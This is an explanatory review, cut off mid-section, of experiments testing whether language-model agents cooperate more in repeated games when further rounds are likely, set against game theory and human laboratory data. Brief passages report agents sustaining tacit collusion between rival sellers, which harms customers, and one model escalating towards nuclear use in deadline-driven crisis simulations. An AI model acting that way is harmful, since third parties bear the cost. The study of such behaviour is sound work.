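# Does a longer shadow of the future make language model agents cooperate?

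## How an expected future can make cooperation pay

The shadow of the future is how much expected future dealings with someone affect a choice made now. For example, a shopkeeper may decide not to cheat a customer because a cheated customer will not return. Game theorists have worked out fairly exactly when the prospect of losing future dealings outweighs the gain from cheating, and economists have tested their answer on people in laboratories since the 1970s. Researchers now run the same experiments on agents built from large language models to learn whether they also cooperate with a partner they expect to meet again.

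A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, chooses each action. The surrounding software gives the model a written description of its situation, carries out the action the model writes, and includes the result in the next description.

Experiments usually give the model a short description of the game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gave each model the rules, the payoffs and the recent moves, and asked for an action with an explanation. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) asked for a single letter with no explanation. The theory below assumes that a player wants as many points as possible. Students in a laboratory are paid for their points, but a model is only told in its prompt that points count. The experiments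 therefore also have to find out how much that statement affects the model's choices.

### The game played once

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

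| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists label the four payoffs T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by both cooperating.

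Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

### The cooperation threshold

If the same two players meet again, each can respond to a defection in a later round. Cooperation that rests on this is called direct reciprocity. How much future rounds matter depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another follows. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ and the third with probability δ², so the average number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). This is two rounds when δ is 0.5, four when it is 0.75 and ten when it is 0.9. Pal and colleagues report the chance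 that the game ends after each round, so their 0.1 corresponds to a δ of 0.9.

A partner using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. The other player has two options worth comparing.

Cooperate throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

Defect from the start: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

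Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP. Moving the terms in δ to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The cooperation threshold is the lowest continuation probability (δ) at which a self-interested player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, given a partner who punishes defection. Here the threshold is 0.5. At that probability the game lasts one more round on average, so a player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 later. At δ = 0.75, steady cooperation is worth 12 points and defection 8. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3.

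Other plans need no separate check. A player who returns to cooperation after defecting gets 0 instead of 1, because the partner keeps defecting. Waiting to defect doesn't help either, because δ is the same after every round, so a player who does better by cooperating in round one faces the same calculation in round ten.

A self-interested player has less reason to cooperate with a more forgiving partner. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Against such a player, one can defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then return to mutual cooperation. This earns 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Steady cooperation is at least as good only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3. When δ is between 0.5 and 2/3, grim trigger would therefore keep a self-interested partner cooperating, but tit-for-tat would not.

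Researchers also often mention win-stay lose-shift. A player using this rule repeats the last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0, so the player cooperates exactly when both players made the same choice in the previous round. With these payoffs, the rule does not deter defection. A single defection against it earns 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, worth 5 + δ, which exceeds the 3 + 3δ from cooperating in both rounds for every δ below 1.

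### When both players know the last round

So far we have assumed an indefinite horizon, meaning the game may end after any round. Suppose instead that the players have a known horizon of exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so it is a one-shot game and both players defect. Their choices in round nine therefore can't change what happens in round ten, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection throughout the game for any known number of rounds.

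In the last round, defection is best whatever a player believes about the partner, as Pal and colleagues point out. But that argument extends to earlier rounds only if each player expects the other to follow the same reasoning. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) note in *Facing the Grim Truth* that against a partner certain to play grim trigger for a known number of rounds, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and defect only there. A player who defects only in the last round can therefore be reasoning perfectly well but doubt that the partner will start defecting early.

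### Why a long future is not enough

According to the folk theorem, the general result on repeated games, players who give the future enough weight can sustain as an equilibrium any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than the worst the other could force on them. These patterns include steady cooperation and many arrangements in which one player does better than the other.

Constant defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, even 0.99. If the partner will always defect, a player who cooperates gives up a point each round and gets nothing in return. A long future therefore makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The economist Jean Tirole called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

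An agent that defects when δ is 0.9 is therefore still consistent with the theory, since it may expect its partner to defect. But a self-interested calculation cannot explain cooperation when δ is 0.1, which must have another explanation, such as concern for the partner or a failure to take in the numbers.

### What people do

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) provides the human benchmark. Dal Bó wanted to distinguish two reasons people might cooperate more at a higher δ, that later punishment weighs more or merely that they expect a longer game. The subjects were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played anonymously for money. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether play continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds, which Dal Bó set equal to the expected length of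 the dice games. No two students played more than one game together.

The table gives cooperation rates, the share of all choices that were cooperative, for each condition. The rates exclude the first three games under each condition, when the students were still learning.

| Expected rounds | Indefinite horizon | Known horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% (δ = 0) | 10% |
| 2 | 27% (δ = 0.5) | 10% |
| 4 | 38% (δ = 0.75) | 21% |

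The length of the game alone cannot explain the gap between the columns. With four rounds expected in both cases, 46% of players cooperated in the first round when the end was uncertain, and 35% did when they knew which round was last. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35% when the end was uncertain and to 11% when it was known, about the same as in a one-shot game.

Dal Bó also tested the theory with two payoff tables that differed by ten points in R and in P. By the formula above, their thresholds are about 0.54 and 0.45, so with a δ of 0.5 mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only under the second table. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first table and in 19% under the second. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but it is a limited guide to how often players cooperate, since about four rounds in five lacked mutual cooperation even where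 it was an equilibrium.

Later experiments explain part of that shortfall. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled the raw data of 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, and found that the effect of δ grows with practice. They estimate that, for one fixed set of payoffs, raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Practice therefore increases cooperation when δ is high and reduces it when δ is low. Their earlier paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), had also found a decline. Each subject played between 23 and 77 games, and cooperation fell to low levels whenever no equilibrium could support it.

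It is not obvious which of those estimates is the fair comparison for a language model. A model that starts each game with no record of earlier ones looks like a beginner, but, as Pal and colleagues observe, its training text includes the published literature on these games.

In the pooled data, cooperation also barely rises when δ is only slightly above the threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute this to doubt about what the partner will do. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the partner is certain to play grim trigger. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to defect in every round, cooperating risks a payoff of 0 in the first round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation then has the higher expected payoff only when δ is above 0.6.

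The higher δ is, the less a player needs to trust the partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. At δ = 0.75, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the player thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the partner is playing grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, about 6% is enough. Experienced people behave roughly as if the required level of trust mattered. In the fifteenth game, 63% cooperated in the first round where cooperation passed the even-odds test, compared with 20% where it failed. Cooperation rates were high only where the conditions were very favourable.

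Altruism seems to explain little of this cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people who give more away in a simple sharing task do not cooperate more in repeated games where cooperation is an equilibrium, and that most subjects said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. Constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of the play, and win-stay lose-shift hardly appears.

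When people know which round will be the last, they learn backward induction slowly and only in part. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. As they gained experience, cooperation in the closing rounds collapsed and the first defection came gradually earlier. But in the eight-round game with the smaller temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% and had not begun to fall by the thirtieth game.

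A common explanation is that people cannot think through so many steps. Embrey and colleagues tested this by pairing a longer game with harsher payoffs and a shorter game with milder ones, so that cooperation needed the same degree of trust in both. First-round cooperation was about equal in the two games. The extra steps of reasoning seem to have mattered less than what the players stood to gain.

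Duffy and colleagues removed all uncertainty about the partner. Their 100 student subjects played 24 games against a computer that they knew used grim trigger, and they saw its move before making their own. The payoffs again put the threshold for cooperation at exactly δ = 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a far steeper rise than among beginners playing one another. Yet only two students made the best choice every time, and more than half cooperated at δ = 0.4, where defection was the better choice.

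Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with δ. Half the students cooperated at least once after triggering the computer's permanent defection, when cooperating could no longer help them. Others defected after a run of cooperation, gambling that the current round was the last. On this evidence, a language model that responded loosely to δ and made some poor moves would not look very different from a person.

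### Four things that experiments mix

Telling an agent that it will deal with the same partner for many more rounds changes several conditions at once. One is the probability of a next round, which is δ in the threshold formula. Another is whether the players know when the game will end. In Dal Bó's matched games, this knowledge changed behaviour even when the expected length stayed the same.

Players must also notice a defection to punish it, and people cooperate less when they can't do so reliably. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment with a δ of about 0.97 in which each player received a private and sometimes false report of the other's move. First-round cooperation was 78% when the reports were right nine times in ten and 44% when they were right six times in ten.

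For a language model agent, the experimenter sets this condition through the memory window, the number of past rounds shown to the agent when it chooses. One round is enough in principle, because tit-for-tat needs only the partner's last move, and an agent can play grim trigger by cooperating only after a round in which both cooperated. An agent that sees no past rounds can't follow any of these rules. If the experimenter raises δ and shows the whole history, the agent also sees a longer record, because games tend to last longer.

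Finally, cooperation can depend on whether players keep the same partner. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with δ at 0.9, in which cooperation reached 55% in fixed pairs and 6% when players changed partners after every round. The expected length of the game was the same in both cases, but a player who defected in the shuffled groups would probably not face the same partner in the next round.

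Reputation can also sustain cooperation. In indirect reciprocity, people cooperate because future partners will learn how they behaved, so that information needs some way to reach those partners. Camera and Casari, in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future* (2009), found that anonymous strangers can keep up cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing one another help considerably. Dal Bó and Fréchette are more cautious about the anonymous case, because the groups that did well had only four members and the payoffs were mild enough that a good deal of cooperation would be expected even in a single meeting. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys the theory for larger populations, where the scope for cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments they can use. When the parties share a resource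 that regrows, restraint has a further benefit, because what they leave today adds to tomorrow's stock.

### Three views of language model agents

One view is that language model agents respond to the future much as people do, cooperating more when they learn that an interaction will probably continue. Another is that whether they cooperate depends on how closely the text resembles a game in their training data, or on whether the prompt suggests fairness or winning, and that the stated δ has little effect.

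A longer future can also encourage collusion and exploitation. The threat of later punishment that keeps two players cooperating can keep two sellers' prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. The sellers' cooperation then harms their customers. And an agent can take advantage of a partner more than once if the partner is sure to come back.

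These views can each be right about different agents or settings, but the first two predict different results when only δ changes. If agents weigh the future as the theory describes, a self-interested agent should stop cooperating once δ drops below 0.5 in the game above. An experiment can show this only by testing values on both sides of 0.5, but Pal and colleagues tested values from 0.5 to 0.99.

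## The case that agents respond to the future

The strongest version of this view is that a capable model cooperates more when its prompt says a game will probably continue, and does so because it takes future rounds into account. A 2025 experiment tested values of δ on both sides of the cooperation threshold and recorded the models' reasons for each move.

### Tournaments on both sides of the threshold

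Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments, in which strategies that score well become more numerous. Each main tournament started with 24 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, so the threshold was again 0.5. Twenty agents were two copies each of ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, random play, and a "suspicious" tit-for-tat that defects first and then copies its partner. The most elaborate strategy, Bayesian, estimated which of four simple strategies its partner was using and played the best reply. The other four agents were two copies of a Google model and two of an OpenAI model.

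A tournament had five phases. In the first, every agent played every other agent once, for a total of 276 matches. The strategies then reproduced. To calculate each strategy's new number of copies, the experimenters divided its score per move by the average across strategies, squared the result and multiplied it by the strategy's current number of copies. They rounded to whole agents and adjusted the total back to 24. A strategy with two copies therefore had to beat the average by about 12% to gain a third copy.

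Before each move, the language model received a prompt with the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round, and the moves from up to the last 20 rounds against its current partner. The prompt also included instructions to maximize its total score and to give a short rationale followed by C or D. The models had no record of earlier matches. The stated chances of ending correspond to δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, or average matches of about ten, four and 1.3 rounds. The table shows the cooperation rates.

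| Model | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google, older) | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, newer) | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI, older) | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, newer) | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall to 2% cooperation is hard to explain by anything except δ. At δ = 0.25, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, so the model can have cooperated in at most about 3% of its openings. The opening prompt contained nothing about the partner and differed between tournaments only in the stated chance of ending. At δ = 0.9, the model must usually have opened by cooperating, because it returned to cooperation too rarely after a defection to have reached 85% otherwise.

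The smaller fall, from 85% to 77%, is less certain. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran two more tournaments at δ = 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 84% of the time in the one that put a random player back into the population in each phase, and 93% of the time in the one where three fifths of the agents were language models. Changing its partners could therefore shift its cooperation rate about as much as moving δ from 0.9 to 0.75 did.

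GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% may only reflect the length of the matches, though it looks like a response in the wrong direction and Payne and Alloui-Cros treat it as a puzzle. In longer matches the model retaliated against defectors, which lowered its cooperation rate, but in matches of 1.3 rounds it seldom had the chance. A model that nearly always opens by cooperating, whatever δ is, would produce the same figures.

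That habit did little harm to GPT-4o mini when matches were long. At δ = 0.9, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two and Bayesian rose to seven. At δ = 0.75, the population did not change. At δ = 0.25, GPT-4o mini and ordinary tit-for-tat had died out by the third phase, and the tournament ended with 16 copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight of suspicious tit-for-tat. By then almost every match consisted of mutual defection, which earned each side 1 point a round.

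Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting only once. This matters more for the survival results, where one early gain or loss can change every later phase, than for the cooperation rates, which are calculated from hundreds or thousands of moves. They also stopped every match at 30 rounds without telling the models, but fewer than 5% of matches reach that point even at δ = 0.9. More seriously, all these models were small, and their makers have since replaced them. Since no tournament used a δ between 0.25 and 0.75, the results can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play near the theoretical threshold of 0.5 or elsewhere in that range.

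### Responses to the previous round

A cooperation rate reflects both a model's own inclination to cooperate and its reaction to its partners. To separate the two, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table gives these conditional cooperation rates for the newer models.

| Outcome of previous round | Gemini, δ = 0.9 | Gemini, δ = 0.75 | Gemini, δ = 0.25 | GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.9 | GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.75 | GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.25 |
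|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Only the partner defected | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 15.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| Only the model defected | 20.2% | 12.8% | 0% | 33.3% | 55.9% | no cases |
| Both defected | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0% | 8.9% | 16.0% | no cases |

At the two higher values of δ, both models almost always continued mutual cooperation and usually punished a defection, but neither played tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player that has just defected against a cooperating partner cooperates in the next round. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at most a fifth of the time, which made its play closer to grim trigger.

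Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as growing steadily more ruthless as δ fell. The step from 0.9 to 0.75 supports this only weakly, since the changes are a few points each and the model became slightly more willing to cooperate after mutual defection. But at 0.25 the model stopped reciprocating and defected whatever had happened, as theory predicts for a self-interested player below the threshold.

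### What the models wrote about the future

The models wrote 31,949 rationales. Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random tenth of them and had two other language models label whether each one mentioned the remaining length of the game, explicitly or implicitly, and whether it included a view of the partner's strategy. The two labelling models agreed on 84% of the labels for game length.

Google's models mentioned the length of the game more often than OpenAI's, though the size of the difference is unclear. The summary figures are 95% for Google and 76% for OpenAI, but the breakdown by value of δ adds up to only about 70% and 58%. At δ = 0.25, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the game's length in 146 of 148 sampled rationales and defected in all but one of those 146.

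In the exception, the model miscalculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, when the correct average is 1.3. It then concluded that cooperation would score better over that many rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning determines the move, because a model that had already chosen its usual defection would not have needed a calculation that favoured cooperation. The argument is reasonable but rests on a single case, and the model could instead have been inclined to cooperate that time and written a calculation to match.

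In some other rationales, models mention the future without giving it the weight the theory requires. GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that a match would end but cooperated anyway, saying this "could foster trust". Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that played only in the tournament dominated by language models, once justified a defection by citing the "high probability" of the game ending, although the chance was 10%.

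Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Gemini discussed its partner's strategy in 92% of its rationales at δ = 0.9 but only 30% at δ = 0.25. This may be another sign of strategic thought, since a partner's plans should matter less in a short game. But about three quarters of moves at δ = 0.25 are opening moves, when there is no past behaviour to discuss, and that alone could explain nearly all of the drop.

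### Models in the place of Dal Bó's students

Zheng and colleagues could compare models with human players, which Payne and Alloui-Cros could not, because they ran six models through Dal Bó's experiment with its original instructions. The prompt told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, who would receive real money for points, and it labeled the two actions with neutral letters. Each session had 24 agents, four copies of each model. With the payoffs used, the threshold was about 0.54.

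The table sets the models' cooperation rates, in per cent, beside those of Dal Bó's students.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | 1 round, known | 2 rounds, known | 4 rounds, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 9 | 27 | 38 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| All six models | 33 | 38 | 38 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 38 | 47 |
| o1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 99 | 38 | 25 | 31 |
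| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 65 | 66 | 25 | 38 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 13 | 25 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Taken together, the models, like the students, cooperated more with an indefinite horizon than with a known one of the same expected length. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models share the human tendency to cooperate when future rounds are possible but apply it more rigidly. Students' cooperation rose by ten points between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, while the models' average did not rise. The researchers saw a similar rigidity in rock-paper-scissors, where people adapted well enough to beat two rule-following programs, while the models, on average, lost to one of them.

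The results for individual models weaken even that partial resemblance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time when δ = 0 but 38% of the time in a game with one known round, although the two games are the same and neither has a future. Zheng and colleagues suspect that wording about continuation was enough to prompt cooperation. Reciprocity cannot explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-constant cooperation at higher δ either, since its partners included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost never cooperated.

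The better evidence that agents respond to the future comes from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Both cooperated 17 to 20 points more at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0, and the two conditions differed only in whether another round could follow. But both cooperated less at δ = 0.75 than at δ = 0.5. The samples are also small, because with four copies of each model, four matches per condition and two sessions, each model made only 32 choices in a one-round game.

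The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time. This is weaker evidence against the view than it may seem, because constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ. But it shows that a model that writes out more reasoning won't necessarily cooperate more when the future is longer.

### As the last round approaches

Games in which the model knows the number of rounds allow another test. As the game nears its end, fewer rounds remain, but the partner and the rules stay the same. If a model cooperates for the sake of future rounds, it should stop cooperating in the last round.

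Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, looked for this in a game where cooperation comes in degrees. Their agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, played a Cournot game, a standard model of firms that choose how much to produce. In the two-player version, an agent that chooses quantity x₁ while its partner chooses x₂ earns

π₁ = x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂).

If each agent maximises its own payoff in a single round, both choose 5 and earn 25. If both hold back to 3.75, both earn about 28.1. But the best reply to a partner who chooses 3.75 is 5.625, which earns about 31.6 and leaves the partner with about 21.1. Each agent is therefore tempted to defect, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such restraint between rival sellers would be tacit collusion.

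To describe the agents' behaviour, Yao and colleagues supposed that each one maximises its own payoff plus a share of its partner's, minus a penalty for unequal quantities:

V₁ = π₁ + θπ₂ − (γ/2)(x₁ − x₂)².

They call θ trust, and it works as a measure of generosity. At θ = 0 the partner's payoff counts for nothing, and at θ = 1 it counts as much as the agent's own. The other weight, γ, measures inequity aversion, or how far the agent will go to keep the two quantities equal. Setting the derivative of V₁ with respect to x₁ to zero gives

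15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0,

from which one can work back from the quantities to the weights.

Both agents began with a quantity of 5. One then cut its quantity to 4 while the other stayed at 5. With γ at zero, this gives θ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. The partner followed, and by round five both had reached 3.75, where θ is 1. When the experimenters forced the partner's quantity up to 5.625, the agent responded with 5. Its most profitable response was about 4.7, so it gave up some of its own payoff to match the partner more closely, which corresponds to γ = 1 in the model. Once the experimenters cut the partner's quantity to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

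Generosity fell at the end of the game. In round nine, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 against a partner at 3.75, so θ dropped to 0.6. In the final round, it played its exact best reply, and θ was 0. Yao and colleagues also report that agents wrote explicitly about how many rounds remained. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they settled at the selfish equilibrium.

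The researchers then fitted a rule for how θ changes. Trust in the next round equals the fraction of rounds remaining, multiplied by a term that shrinks quickly if the partner exceeds the cooperative quantity. If agents can see only the total and not one another's choices, trust is close to zero under this rule. Under a second rule, γ grows when the partner takes too much, fades as the partner makes amends, and drops to zero in the last round, when punishment is no longer useful.

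The rule for trust predicts the direction of the change but not its timing. With ten rounds and a cooperative partner, it gives a θ of 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, whereas the reported values are 1.0 and 0.6. The agents seem to have kept cooperating until late in the game, as in last-round defection, rather than becoming gradually more selfish from the start. The exact weights are also uncertain, because each choice gives one equation for two unknowns.

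It is harder to say how much of the cooperation came from the horizon. In a second game, agents bid for shares of a resource. Their prompt included an explanation that low bids would benefit everyone, and advice to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. When agents in the Cournot game were told only to seek the highest total over all rounds, they changed their quantities slowly and the result depended on their random first choices.

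A much larger comparison found the same late drop in some current models but not in others. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the prompts for most games stated that there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, but it never cooperated in round ten. In their written reasons, Gemini 3 models often referred to trust and reputation until round nine, and then to strategy and defection.

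A late switch like this can be the best plan against some of the fixed strategies the frontier models faced, such as grim trigger. The sudden drop is strong evidence that the model's cooperation depended on having a next round. Affonso ran only one trial of each frontier model against each strategy in each game, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop from above 54% to zero.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and still did so in 57% of final rounds. Much of the decline probably came from retaliation, since the model cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a partner's defection. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, though the experiment cannot rule out that it did not apply backward induction. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, defected almost throughout, so its cooperation could hardly fall at the end. *Reputation, Strategy,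 and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 differed from one another in the last round.

Deadlines can also have a large effect outside simple games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear states in nine open-ended games and 12 with a deadline. The study scored each action on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was near 850 in both. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when losing by a fixed turn would be final, which fits the idea that it held back in open-ended games for the sake of later turns. But the deadlines were part of particular crisis scenarios, so the two kinds of game also differed in their stories.

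### The same past with a different future

In most of these games, agents with a longer future also have a different history to react to. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by showing models identical records and asking for a single choice in round 41. They told the models either that this was the final round, or that δ was 0.99, the choice would be visible in future rounds, and the goal was long-run points. They tested seven families of small, openly available models, each at three stages of training.

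The effect depended heavily on the game. When players shared a common resource, restraint rose from 44% under the final-round prompt to 59% under the continuing one. Payoffs in this version depended only on the current round, so the models were not saving stock for later. The increase was 6 points in models that had only initial training on text, 14 after training on example answers, and 25 after further training on preferences or rewards. This pattern fits the claim that more fully trained models respond more to the future.

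In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player can pay to benefit the others, however, cooperation rose only from 61% to 64%, and results varied widely across model families. Contributions to a public good did not change on average. In a game where two players do best by both making high claims but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, the continuing prompt lowered claims by 13 points, making the models less cooperative. The continuing prompt also included a long-run goal and a statement that choices would be visible later, so Liu and colleagues measured the combined effect of these instructions, not the effect of δ alone.

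A model's size may also affect whether it responds to the future. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) cooperated more when it was told the probability of another round than when it knew the number of rounds, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens. Smaller models responded the same way in both cases. But the larger model did not defect in the known last round, and the study attributes the difference to a learned association between indefinite games and cooperation.

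Experiments that vary δ itself give the view less support. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which cooperation by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed with δ. *CoopEval* (2026), whose models included GPT-5.2, also found that cooperation in repeated games was insensitive to δ over the values it tested. Pal and colleagues tested newer models too, but they did not test δ below 0.5, and the collapse in Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation came at 0.25.

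## The case that training and wording decide, not the future

A model can cooperate in long games without giving the future any weight. Its training may have given it a habit of cooperating, as another model's may have given it a habit of defecting. On this view, the stated chance of another round is just part of the prompt, and it affects the model's choices less than a single sentence about winning or fairness does. The view fits GPT-4o mini, which cooperated almost every time at a δ of 0.25, and the insensitivity to δ in *CoopEval*.

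Training and wording are partly rival explanations, because the more one sentence in the prompt can change a model's play, the less its training can have fixed. So the view is most plausible if training sets a default that the model follows unless the prompt directs it otherwise, and if δ is too weak a cue to change that default.

### Five questions instead of a game

When two models play each other, each one's moves depend on the other's. Pal and colleagues avoided this by describing a situation to a model, with no partner, and asking for its next move. Five answers are enough to reconstruct any strategy that depends only on the previous round: the model's first move, and its move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

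They put each question 50 times to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The letters L and R stood for cooperation and defection, and the prompt described the interaction only as lasting "several rounds". The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative.

| Situation | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
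|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| Both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |

All five models usually opened by cooperating and always continued mutual cooperation. They differed in how readily they returned to it after a defection. GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger, while Claude's match a rule called Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which the partner alone defected.

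Forgiver is easy to exploit. Against a partner who always defects, it cooperates in the first round, defects in the second, and cooperates again in the third because both players have just defected. The partner earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. As with win-stay lose-shift, this is worth more than steady cooperation at every δ below 1, so a self-interested partner has no reason to cooperate with Claude's rule in any game that might end.

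Claude's rule still won 12 of the 15 tournaments in which Pal and colleagues pitted the five models' strategies against one another. The other strategies mostly opened by cooperating too, so it faced little exploitation.

The researchers chose settings that make most of these models answer a given prompt in nearly the same way each time, so 50 identical answers are closer to one observation than to 50. The counts are adequate evidence of whether a model leans firmly one way, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a slightly different prompt.

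### From one round to a hundred

Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the chance that the interaction would end after each round. They used four values, corresponding to δ of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, or an average of two, five, ten and 100 rounds. In a control, the prompt did not mention rounds and said there would be no further interaction with the other agent. The table shows first-round cooperation, again out of 50.

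| Model | One-shot | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini | 8 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The four columns with a stated δ provide much of the evidence for the training view. Claude's answers to all five questions did not change with δ, and Llama's barely did. GPT-4o always opened by cooperating. After mutual defection, it cooperated 13 times out of 50 at δ = 0.5, then 30, 17 and 17 times as δ rose, so its rate changed but showed no consistent trend.

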